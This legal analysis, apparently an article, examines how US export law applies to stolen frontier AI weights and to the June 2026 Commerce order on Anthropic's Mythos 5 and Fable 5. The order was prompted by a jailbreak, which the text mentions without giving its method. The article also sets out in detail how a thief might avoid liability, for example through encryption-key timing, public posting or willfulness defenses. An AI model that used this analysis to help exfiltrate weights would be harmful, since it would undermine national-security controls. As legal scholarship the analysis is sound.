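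Other rules depend on what the recipient plans to do. An exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if he knows it will help make chemical or biological weapons, and similar rules cover certain nuclear and missile activities. Another rule covers items that will be used to develop or produce chips at an advanced Chinese chip plant, which could matter for a model that is good at engineering. Separate BIS restrictions issued in 2021 cover Americans whose own activities support weapons programs or foreign military intelligence.

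Most of these rules depend on what the exporter knows about the recipient's plans. Under the weapons rule, a prosecutor would need evidence that the engineer knew about the recipient's weapons program or was aware of a high probability that it existed. Messages between them might prove this. The fear that a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon would not be enough by itself. An engineer who sold the weights to an anonymous broker for cryptocurrency might have known almost nothing about the final user, and would be harder to charge under these rules than someone who dealt with the user directly.

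The foreign company that later buys the stolen copy faces the same rules if it sends the weights to a third country. It could also violate the EAR by dealing in an item that it knows was exported unlawfully. That rule requires an earlier export violation, and theft alone is not one. If the engineer's upload to the startup needed no license, knowing that the file was stolen would not by itself put the buyer in violation of export law.

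### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

BIS can close some of these gaps for a particular transaction by sending an "is informed" letter. Ordinarily, the agency identifies an item and a risk, such as diversion to a foreign military program, and notifies a company that it needs a license for specified exports. The item does not have to be on the control list. The requirement takes effect as soon as the company receives the notice, with no public comment period.

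Before 2026, BIS had used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, they usually concerned specific counterparties and often preceded public restrictions. In August 2022, for example, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a license to send its most advanced data-center chips to China, and six weeks later the agency published a general rule on such chips.

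Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used this method on June 12, 2026, in a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain an individual license before exporting, reexporting or transferring the AI models Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreign nationals anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, also reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic responded by shutting down both models worldwide.

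The dispute behind the order was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards are supposed to block. Reddie (2026) traced the jailbreak to a researcher at Amazon, whose findings reached officials through the company's chief executive, in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Rozenshtein reported the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the export control was a last resort.

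Anthropic answered that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. The company said the government had known about them before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

The two sides disagreed mainly about how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do, and neither published enough to settle it. If other public models could produce the same results, restricting two models would achieve little. The government's concern would be stronger if the method could unlock much more than the tester had demonstrated. The worry was about what people could make Fable do while it ran on servers Anthropic controlled, not about someone stealing its weights.

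### The legal basis and the withdrawal

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two authorities. The first, section 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or the other named countries. The second, ECRA's 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.

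The worldwide scope of the order fits the first authority poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd that Commerce had used a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict access for every foreign national, without saying which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Mayer Brown thought the reported hacking capabilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing some risk, but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

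Commerce could reply that 744.22(b) also covers diversion, so an export to a friendly country can need a license if the item is likely to be sent on to another country. This argument is reasonable for weights, because a copy in Paris can reach Beijing in hours and the developer may never find out. It is much weaker for a Canadian lawyer who types questions into Fable and never has a copy to pass on. The next section covers a separate dispute about whether remote use is an export at all.

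The ECRA provision has no list of countries, so it could support a worldwide control more easily. But it applies to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process, which the statute requires to include public notice and comment. A challenger could ask whether Mythos and Fable had been through that process. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority.

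Commerce began to relax the order three days later. In a second letter, Lutnick wrote that he had considered "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Anthropic described the approved recipients as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not lift the license requirement for Fable 5.

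On June 30, Lutnick removed the license requirement for both models. Frenkel and Swanson of the New York Times, who saw the letter, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

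The withdrawal came one week after the lawsuit and gave the court less reason to decide whether the order was lawful. Commerce also kept some influence over Anthropic, which no longer needs a license under the June order but risks another letter if it abandons the agreed measures. For theft, the weights of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 returned to their earlier legal position, and a thief who sends them abroad today does not violate the June order.

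### Whom an "is informed" letter binds

Suppose an Anthropic engineer had stolen the weights of Mythos 5 on June 20, while the order was in force, and uploaded them to an unlisted startup in Shenzhen. Anthropic plainly needed a license to send the file there, but the engineer probably did not need one.

Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to inform a party "individually by specific notice" that a license is required. BIS addressed the June notice to Anthropic. An employee who sends weights abroad as part of his job is carrying out the company's export, and he may be personally liable if he knows about the notice. An engineer who steals the weights and sends them abroad is making his own export, and BIS has not informed him that he needs a license.

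A prosecutor could argue that the requirement attached to the models and so bound everyone, but this reading is hard to reconcile with the text. In its favor, Lutnick named both models and demanded a license before any export to a foreign person, and the engineer would have known what he was taking. The reading also serves the rule's purpose, because the danger from a copy in Shenzhen does not depend on who sent it. But if an individual notice bound everyone, BIS would not need the other two methods in the same sentence, an amendment to the regulations and a separate notification, both published in the Federal Register. Courts are also reluctant to stretch unclear rules in criminal cases.

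The prosecution would have a better argument if the engineer had tricked a colleague into sending the file through the company's normal channels. Anthropic would then be the exporter, and the engineer would have caused the export. Under 18 U.S.C. 2(b), a person who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if "another" performed it can be punished as if he had committed it himself. The prosecution would still have to prove that the engineer acted willfully, and a thief who never saw a confidential letter would have an obvious defense.

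None of these rules would reach a hacker in another country, because he would have received no notice and would be copying the weights himself without causing Anthropic to export anything. Much the same is true of someone who buys a stolen copy.

An individual letter thus mainly restricts the company that lawfully holds the weights. In June, Anthropic needed permission even to let its own foreign employees work with the models, whereas a thief was probably under no new duty. A letter could still make theft less likely if it stops a developer from placing copies in foreign data centers, since there would be fewer places to steal them from. But Reddie noted that leading American developers typically keep their weights on servers in the United States, so this benefit would often be small.

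A letter might be more useful after a theft. Suppose investigators learn that a stolen file is on an American cloud company's server abroad. BIS could inform the company that it needs a license for any further transfer because of the risk of diversion to Chinese military intelligence. The company would probably comply, and a manager who knowingly moved the file anyway would be easier to prosecute than the original thief. The letter only works while the file is held by a business that takes American law seriously.

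BIS could reach thieves more directly by publishing the requirement. It already does something similar with its Military End-User List, which section 744.21 describes as one way to inform exporters about risky recipients. A notification under 744.22(b) might state that anyone sending the weights of specified models to China needs a license because of the danger of diversion to military intelligence. Publication in the Federal Register counts as legal notice to everyone, so an engineer could no longer say that the requirement applied only to his employer. He could still deny knowing about it, which matters for criminal intent, but developers could make that denial less plausible by telling their staff about the requirement.

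### Whether weights may return to the control list

BIS does not appear to be working on a new listing of weights. The November 2026 rule added controls on the use of chips in foreign data centers, including a new "is informed" power. However, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that power as covering exports of specified items under a rule about computing hardware. The accompanying software and technology controls apply to the chips and servers, not to a model merely because it runs on them. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items, has not become law. Even if Congress passed it, someone would still have to decide which models to control.

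In June, shortly before Commerce withdrew the Anthropic order, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items that need a control before the government has settled on a permanent entry. BIS would identify the technical features that worried it, then list models with those features. It used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. A listing lasts one year unless BIS extends it. Unlike the June letter, a listing would apply to anyone who exported the item, including a thief.

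ECRA exempts BIS from the usual requirement to invite comments before issuing a rule, so a new listing could take effect very quickly. Writing a good definition of the models it covers would take longer, because the number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and capabilities are hard to measure. BIS could instead name individual models, as Lutnick did in June, but it would have to update the list with almost every major release.

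## When moving or opening up weights counts as an export

Even if BIS listed weights again, a prosecutor would still have to prove that someone exported them. The main definition of an export in BIS's *Part 734* is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. Uploading a file to a foreign server and carrying a drive on a flight abroad both meet this definition.

### Sending weights out of the country

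When the engineer copies the weights from the developer's servers to his own laptop in California, he has probably committed theft but has not exported anything. He exports the weights when he uploads the file and the data leaves the United States. Sending the file through a server in Tokyo would not help him, because the EAR treat an item that only passes through a country on its way somewhere else as an export to the final destination.

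The EAR's glossary defines an "exporter" as a person in the United States with the authority to control the sending of an item abroad. Someone who steals weights has no such authority, but this is unlikely to be a defense, because ECRA makes it unlawful for any "person" to violate the regulations or cause a violation.

A developer that sends its own weights to a foreign data center is clearly the exporter, and the export occurs when the file leaves the country. If the developer later copies the model from a data center in Ireland to one in Japan, that transfer is a reexport.

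A foreign company that buys a stolen copy of the weights has not exported it from the United States. If a broker in Vietnam sends the file to a buyer in Dubai, the broker reexports it. The buyer may share responsibility if it downloads the file from the broker's server itself, because the definition of a reexport covers "taking" an item across a border as well as sending it. If both are in Dubai, the handover is an in-country transfer, which BIS defines as a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. The buyer itself reexports the weights if it sends them to a third country.

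### Release to a foreign person

An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. For a researcher who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, that country is Canada. The rule does not cover US citizens, US permanent residents or "protected individuals", a category that includes many refugees, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. Releasing controlled technology in California to a Chinese citizen with a green card is therefore not a deemed export.

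A release can happen when an inspection reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or through a spoken or written exchange. The same applies abroad, so if the buyer in Dubai lets a Russian engineer work with the weights, it may be making a deemed reexport to Russia.

The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, so it matters whether weights count as object code. Source code is the instructions a programmer writes, and object code is the converted form that a computer executes. Like object code, weights are unreadable to people and useful only when a computer runs the model. But they are not converted from source code, and they are not instructions. A separate program contains the instructions for running the model and reads the weights as data.

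Weights fit better under "technology," which includes information necessary to use an item, because nobody can use a model without its weights. Harvard Law Review concluded that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the architecture together make up the whole working model. BIS evidently took the same view in 2025, since its exemption for certain foreign employees would otherwise have served no purpose. With 4E091 gone, however, no provision expressly classifies weights.

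Suppose the engineer hands a drive containing the weights to a visiting Chinese researcher in Palo Alto. If weights are technology, the handover is itself an export to China. If they are object code, there is no export until somebody takes or sends the file out of the country. A defendant might also argue that weights are neither technology nor software, since the EAR do not cover information outside the definition of technology. A court would probably reject this argument because the definition is broad and the weights are necessary for running the model's software.

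### When a hacker takes the file

Section 734.15(b) covers a hacker in Shenzhen who downloads weights from a server in Oregon, even if he falls outside the glossary's definition of an exporter, which requires someone in the United States. The section requires the same authorization for any act that causes a release of technology or software "to yourself or another person" as for an export to that person.

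The provision covers releases made through "access information", such as passwords, network access codes and decryption keys for encrypted material. It adds "or otherwise", so it can also apply to a hacker who uses a software flaw instead of a password. An engineer who gives a friend abroad access to the system could be causing a release to "another person".

A hacker's intrusion violates export law only if he needed a license to take the file, which depends, as with the engineer, on who receives it. A hacker working for himself probably needs no license to take it to China, but one working for Huawei does. Section 734.15(b) therefore brings foreign hackers within export law but doesn't close the gaps in the license requirements.

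The provision also applies most clearly if weights count as technology. The main definition of release refers to technology and source code, and BIS expressly added object code only for a neighboring section on passing keys. If a court classified weights as object code, a prosecutor might have to rely on their transmission out of the country instead.

Breaking into a network is probably not a release by itself. Harvard Law Review recounted that, in a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. If a hacker copies the weights to a rented server in Virginia and downloads them to Shenzhen a week later, a prosecutor might argue that he released them to himself in Virginia, but the download is the safer event to charge.

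A developer whose weights are stolen by hackers has almost certainly not exported them. BIS does count it as an export to make certain encryption software available for transfer abroad without adequate precautions against unauthorized transfers. No equivalent rule covers other software or technology, so a developer does not export its weights merely by guarding them badly.

BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but it would be a strain to call this the developer's own transmission, because the developer's server sent the file at the hacker's command. The developer would be in a worse position if it knew about the intrusion and let it continue, because the EAR also prohibit causing or permitting a violation. Even then, BIS would have to show that the hacker's transfer required a license.

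### Encrypted copies and keys

Under section 734.18, sending or storing an unclassified file abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. The file must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a federal standard or be at least as effective. Data that only passes through a country under a US arms embargo on the internet does not count as stored there.

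BIS's exclusion suits companies that keep data on cloud servers around the world, but its text does not limit it to the data's owners. If the engineer encrypts the weights and uploads them to Shenzhen, he cannot use the exclusion because China is under an arms embargo. If he uploads the encrypted weights to Singapore and keeps the only key, he may not have exported anything yet.

His legal position changes when he sends the startup the key. Under section 734.19, if he knows that sending the key will result in an unauthorized release, he needs authorization comparable to what he would need to send the file. Sending the key may also cause a release under section 734.15(b). Once the startup downloads the file to Shenzhen, the file no longer qualifies for the exclusion, even if it is still encrypted.

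Encryption can thus delay the export by weeks or months. If investigators arrest the engineer after the file reaches Singapore and before he shares the key, he may have completed a theft but not an export. They would then need evidence of an attempt or a conspiracy, such as messages in which he promised to deliver the key.

A developer can use the same exclusion for ordinary backups. If it stores an encrypted copy of its weights in Ireland and keeps the keys to itself, it has not exported them. But the machines there have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the exclusion then no longer clearly protects the developer, especially if foreign staff at the data center can reach the decrypted file.

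### Weights that a thief posts online

If a thief posts the weights on a public website, anyone in the world can download them. The weights may then no longer be subject to the EAR, because such posting counts as publication under section 734.7, which does not expressly require the owner's consent.

On this literal reading, once a thief has posted the weights publicly, anyone else could export them without violating the EAR. A Chinese laboratory could download the file, and an American could email another copy to Beijing. The government might reply that stolen weights are never available "without restrictions", as the section requires, because the owner can demand their removal and sue people who use them. That would be a sensible reason for BIS to amend the rule, but it is a weak reading of the current one. The section's examples all concern whether the public can get the material, and none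 mentions who has the right to release it.

A prosecutor might do better by focusing on the upload. If the thief sends the file to a server in the Netherlands, it crosses the border shortly before the public can download it, while it is still unpublished. BIS has a separate provision for sending unpublished material to editors, conference organizers and certain researchers, which suggests that transfers before publication are not automatically exempt. But this argument would also apply to a company that lawfully releases an open model through a foreign website, and a court would probably be reluctant to treat every such release as an export.

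The exclusion is less likely to help a thief who shares the weights with a smaller group. Posting them on a paid site can count as publication if anyone can subscribe, but invitation-only forums and private sales are not open to the public.

Harvard Law Review suggested that the publication rule might also have helped Anthropic against the June 2026 order. This is unconvincing for the weights, because the many people who could use Fable could not obtain a copy or pass one on.

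### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The June order raised a more basic question, because most of the people it cut off had only typed prompts and received replies.

For years BIS had held that remote computing of this kind was not an export. In guidance that WilmerHale quoted, BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traced this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion on renting out computing capacity, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS applied similar reasoning to software on American servers. Remote use by foreigners was not an export if they could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

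Harvard Law Review applied this reasoning to Fable. A user sends text over the internet and gets text back, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. If a release has to reveal technology, an ordinary conversation with the model is not a release.

Distillation is the best practical objection to this view. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Commerce could therefore argue that access to the model gives away much of what export control is meant to protect, even if the weights never move.

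Harvard Law Review answered with an analogy to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. The possibility of extracting something valuable has therefore not been enough to count as a release. The analogy works for foreign users inside the United States but is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export.

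The better reading of the present definitions is that letting users abroad query a model does not export its weights, even if they could use the answers for distillation. Distillation does not send them the original weights. It produces new weights, often for a model of a different size, that imitate some of the original's behavior. It also takes many queries, so it can't explain why a single question from a lawyer in Toronto should count as an export. The risk of distillation is still a good reason to restrict mass querying. Any control on weights alone leaves a substantial gap, because a foreign laboratory could copy part of a model's ability without anyone exporting the file.

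Rozenshtein argues that some of a model's output is itself technology, an argument that avoids the problem of release. Suppose a user in Tehran asks a model on an American server for help with a controlled hacking tool and receives working instructions that have never been published. If those instructions are necessary for developing the tool, the provider may have exported technology to Iran without realizing it.

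This argument is persuasive for an individual reply, but it covers only a small share of replies. Recipes, essays and most computer code have nothing to do with controlled items, and a reply that only repeats published information is generally outside the EAR. Rozenshtein thought that a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous replies. Harvard Law Review added that the June letter named the two models but did not identify a type of output or a controlled item that the outputs would help develop. At most, users could access replies that the model has not yet written.

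### The Legion lawsuit

A court briefly had the chance to settle the dispute. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued the government in June, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. In its suit, filed in federal court in Washington, it called the harm from losing access "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement. Anthropic was not a party.

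In *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, the company argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also disputed that using a model in the cloud is a release under the export regulations. Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reported on July 7 that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the license requirement. The court never decided whether remote use is an export.

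### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered settling the matter by statute. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate "remote access" as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The text printed in the Congressional Record (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network, to an item that is physically somewhere else. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

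The bill's supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centers, but the bill's wording covers any item under ECRA and could include a model on an American server. One cosponsor told the House that the bill dealt with people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition has no such limit and would also cover a foreign person from Canada.

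The bill would also make a hacker liable earlier. Under the current rules, a prosecutor would probably wait for the file to leave the country or reach the hacker in usable form. Under the bill, BIS could require a license for the access itself, so a hacker might violate export law by opening the weights on the developer's server. This part of the definition would not cover an American insider, because he is not a foreign person.

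The bill describes remote access as purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, but states that this wording does not reduce the mental state required for criminal liability under ECRA. Prosecutors would still have to prove willfulness in a criminal case, though a careless user might face a civil penalty.

Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told the House that under current laws and regulations, physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items." A defendant could quote this against Commerce's position in the June order, but courts usually give little weight to what a later Congress thinks an older statute means, and lawmakers sometimes pass bills to clarify a power an agency already has. BIS's own long-standing advice is better evidence for the defendant.

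The bill has been in the Senate since January. The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act* listed it as referred to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defense package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* named them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, and did not mention the Remote Access Security Act. Unless the Remote Access Security Act passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

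### How the November 2026 chip rule treats remote computing

BIS has already restricted some remote computing without waiting for the bill. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. About 760 of the Nvidia data-center chips that went on sale in 2022 would reach it.

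The rule requires a license to send advanced chips and servers abroad if the exporter knows that a data center will use them in this way, but it does not treat computing power itself as an export. It also covers hardware already abroad. If a data center in Malaysia starts serving a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer of the chips, although nobody has moved them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the requirement also applies when remote access is used to train or supply models for such customers.

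This approach ties the rule to physical items that BIS already controls, but the rule may still exceed the agency's powers. WilmerHale pointed out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. According to The Legal 500, the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote use but does not overturn it. The rule does not make an ordinary prompt to a model in Virginia an export or apply to a stolen file of weights.

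BIS also maintains that supplying such computing power to Chinese companies from third countries was already unlawful. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explained BIS's argument that an October 2023 rule restricted chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, and that this wording included chips whose computing power the entity rented. The old rule did not say so expressly, and many companies had assumed the opposite. BIS could try to reinterpret "release" in a similar way to cover remote use of a model. A defendant prosecuted for conduct before that change could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which would make it hard to prove that he knew he was breaking the law.

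## The criminal offense under the Export Control Reform Act

ECRA's *§ 4819. Penalties*, in the U.S. Code, lists unlawful acts and sets criminal punishments only for people who commit them willfully, so what a defendant knew about the law matters.

### What prosecutors have to prove

To convict someone of an unlicensed export, prosecutors must prove that the item was subject to the EAR, that the EAR required a license for the transfer, that the defendant exported the item without one, and that he did so willfully.

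For unlisted weights, the license requirement is the hard part to prove, because prosecutors must prove the fact that triggered it, such as the recipient's place on the Entity List. Unlisted items can still support a case. Torres Law's *EAR Enforcement Actions in 2021* (2022) described civil charges against a company that shipped four temperature-cycling machines, worth $104,067, to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary in Shenzhen. The machines were unlisted (EAR99) but needed a license because HiSilicon was on the Entity List.

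The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Sotis* (2023) is a criminal case about dual-use goods. Peter Sotis ran a Florida company that sold a Libyan buyer four rebreathers, which let divers swim without releasing bubbles. A senior engineer at Commerce testified that this model needed a license for Libya. At trial, Sotis did not dispute that a license was required or that he had none, but on appeal he argued that he had not acted willfully. Prosecutors charged him under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) because the shipment took place in 2016, two years before Congress passed ECRA. IEEPA also punishes willful violations, so decisions under it are a good guide to ECRA.

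Besides illegal exports, the unlawful acts include lying to federal officials during an investigation under the EAR and doing anything with intent to evade the regulations. An engineer who tells a Commerce agent that he deleted his copy of the weights, when he has hidden it on a drive, could face a charge for the lie as well as the export.

### Penalties, attempts and accomplices

The maximum punishment for each violation is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. An engineer who uploads the weights in ten parts on ten days might face ten counts. Judges usually impose much less than the maximum; Sotis, for example, received 57 months. The sentencing guidelines, which the next section covers, influence the sentence more than the maximum does.

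A convicted defendant also forfeits property he used in the crime, the gross proceeds, and the item or technology he exported. The engineer would lose his laptop, the cryptocurrency the buyer paid him, and any copy of the weights within the court's reach, but a forfeiture order would not recover the copy in Shenzhen.

Commerce can also bar a convicted person from exporting anything for up to ten years. It took away Sotis's export privileges in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges*. Convictions under several other statutes, including those on smuggling and national-defense secrets, can lead to the same bar, but a conviction for trade-secret theft or economic espionage alone cannot. The bar would probably matter more to a company that depends on American chips than to an engineer facing prison.

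Prosecutors can charge an attempt before the weights reach a foreign buyer. They generally have to prove that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step toward it. If the engineer has stored an encrypted copy in Singapore and promised Huawei the key, the upload is probably a substantial step. The buyer might also be a government agent, since ECRA lets Commerce set up businesses for undercover operations. An engineer who thought he was dealing with Huawei could then be guilty of an attempt even though Huawei would never have received anything.

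A mistake about the law has a different effect. If the engineer sends the weights to an unlisted startup while wrongly believing that every such transfer to China needs a license, his belief does not make the transfer a crime, because export law allows it.

Conspiracy requires an agreement to break the law. The general federal conspiracy statute also requires at least one member to take some step to carry out the plan, and its maximum sentence for most offenses is five years. ECRA's own conspiracy provision does not mention such a step and carries the full 20-year maximum. In *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court refused to read a similar requirement into a money-laundering statute that did not mention one, and the same reasoning would probably apply to ECRA.

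People who help commit the offense can also be guilty. ECRA's penalty clause does not repeat the word "willfully" before "aids and abets", but courts ordinarily require an accomplice to intend that the crime succeed. A colleague who lent the engineer a password, believing it was for routine maintenance, would not be guilty of aiding the export.

### Buyers of a stolen copy

A foreign company that buys stolen weights may be liable even if it never sends them anywhere. Section 764.2(e) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764* prohibits anyone from buying, storing, using, financing or transferring an item subject to the EAR if they know an export violation has occurred in connection with it. ECRA contains almost the same prohibition.

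Suppose the engineer sends the weights to Huawei without a license, and a broker later offers a copy to a company in Dubai. The company is not on any list and has no military customers, so an American developer could have sent it the same weights without a license. But it violates the EAR if it buys the copy knowing about the illegal export to Huawei, and arguably violates it again each time it runs the model.

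The prohibition also covers violations that are about to occur or that someone intends to commit. An American who stores the file while the engineer negotiates with Huawei, or an investor who finances the deal, could therefore be liable before anything leaves the country.

Because awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge under the EAR, the company in Dubai could not protect itself by telling the broker to leave out the details. The prosecution would still have to prove that the company acted willfully. If a foreign executive sincerely believed that American law did not apply to a purchase in Dubai, that belief would be a real defense to a criminal charge unless emails or legal advice contradicted it.

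### What "willfully" means

The leading case on willfulness is the Supreme Court's *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan had no federal license to deal in guns. He had other people buy pistols for him in Ohio, assured them that he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on street corners in Brooklyn. This was strong evidence that he knew he was breaking the law, but no evidence showed that he had heard of the federal licensing requirement.

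The Court upheld Bryan's conviction 6–3. It held that a person acts willfully if he knows that his conduct is unlawful, even if he does not know about the licensing requirement. The Court had required more knowledge in cases about tax crimes and splitting up cash transactions to avoid bank reports, because those laws were so technical that they could catch people who thought they were doing nothing wrong. That risk did not arise in Bryan's case because he knew his conduct was unlawful.

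The Sixth Circuit applied this standard to technical data in *United States v. Roth* (2011). John Roth, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project that used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of small drones. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to restricted material and carried project reports to China on a lecture trip. He had signed a contract acknowledging that the work was subject to export controls. The university's export-control officer had also told him that the data was controlled and that he could not take any of it abroad.

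Roth argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data was on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of weapons and related technology. The Sixth Circuit held that they only had to prove he knew his action was unlawful. It upheld his conviction for exporting a proposal that nobody had opened during the trip, because he knew the underlying research was controlled. He received a 48-month sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

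Roth's case came under the Arms Export Control Act, which covers military items, but courts have read "willfully" much the same way in civilian trade cases. The Second Circuit applied *Bryan* to the embargo on Iran in an opinion posted by FindLaw. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, did the same in *United States v. Mousavi* (2010) and did not require the defendant to know about the licensing rule. ECRA also uses "willfully", so the same standard probably applies.

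A defendant could still argue that the EAR resemble tax law more than gun law. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that only educated people with unusual access to military technology can export defense articles. Frontier weights are also hard to get, but companies lawfully send unlisted software abroad every day, and even an expert may not know which recipients make an export illegal. The argument would help a developer that misread the rules much more than someone who had been warned.

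### A thief who has never heard of export law

The engineer may know that he is stealing the weights but not that export law restricts where he can send them. Whether he acts willfully depends on which law he must know he is breaking.

Justice Antonin Scalia raised this problem in his dissent in *Bryan*, arguing that if knowledge of any illegality were enough, Bryan could be guilty of unlicensed gun dealing because he knew he had double-parked the car he sold the guns from. The majority did not explain where it would draw the line. On the broadest reading of its opinion, the engineer's knowledge that he was committing theft would be enough for an export conviction.

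The D.C. Circuit (2019) rejected that reading in *United States v. Burden*. The defendants had shipped rifle magazines and a mount to Thailand without a license, and prosecutors also presented evidence that they were evasive about importing the goods there. The trial judge told the jury it could convict only if the defendants knew "the conduct" was unlawful. The appeals court worried that jurors might have convicted them partly for knowing they were breaking Thai law. It instructed the trial court to make clear at any retrial that the defendants had to know the unlicensed export itself was unlawful. One judge disagreed on this point because she thought the original instructions were clear enough.

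Like the import into Thailand, the engineer's theft is illegal and closely connected to the export, but it is a separate offense. A prosecutor might answer that the engineer knows his conduct is unlawful because he steals and exports the weights with the same upload. Under *Burden*, this would not be enough, because he could know that the upload was theft without knowing that it was an illegal export. The D.C. Circuit's reading is also the better one, because otherwise every thief who sent stolen property to a restricted recipient would be a willful export violator, and the willfulness requirement would have little effect.

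Other courts have used different language. According to the D.C. Circuit's survey, the Third Circuit required a defendant to know that he could not export the particular item, and the Fourth required general knowledge that the export was illegal. The Second Circuit required only that he know "that what he was doing was illegal", which is more helpful to a prosecutor. These courts were responding to defendants who argued that a conviction required knowledge of the details of export law, so their statements do not settle the case of someone whose only guilty knowledge concerns theft.

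The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Pulungan* (2009) is the engineer's best precedent. Doli Pulungan tried to send 100 riflescopes to Indonesia. He planned to route them through Saudi Arabia because his clients had told him that the United States had an arms embargo on Indonesia. The embargo had ended two years earlier, but the scopes still needed a license because the State Department had classified them as military items. Pulungan had lied to business associates about the order and clearly thought he was breaking the law. The court reversed his conviction because he had meant to evade an embargo that no longer existed, and the prosecution had not proved that he knew about the license requirement. The court reasoned that intent to commit one kind of offense does not carry over to a different kind.

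The Seventh Circuit's decision is weaker authority because the government had conceded that "willfully" required knowledge of the license requirement. The court did not decide whether the concession was correct, and most other courts would require less. But its point about different kinds of offenses does not depend entirely on the concession, and *Burden* supports that point.

An engineer could also be wrong about why he needs a license. Suppose he remembers the Diffusion Rule, has not heard about its repeal, and sends the weights to Huawei without a license, believing that the rule still requires one. He is wrong about 4E091, but he does need a license because Huawei is on the Entity List. Most courts would probably consider this willful, since he knew that exporting the file without a license was illegal.

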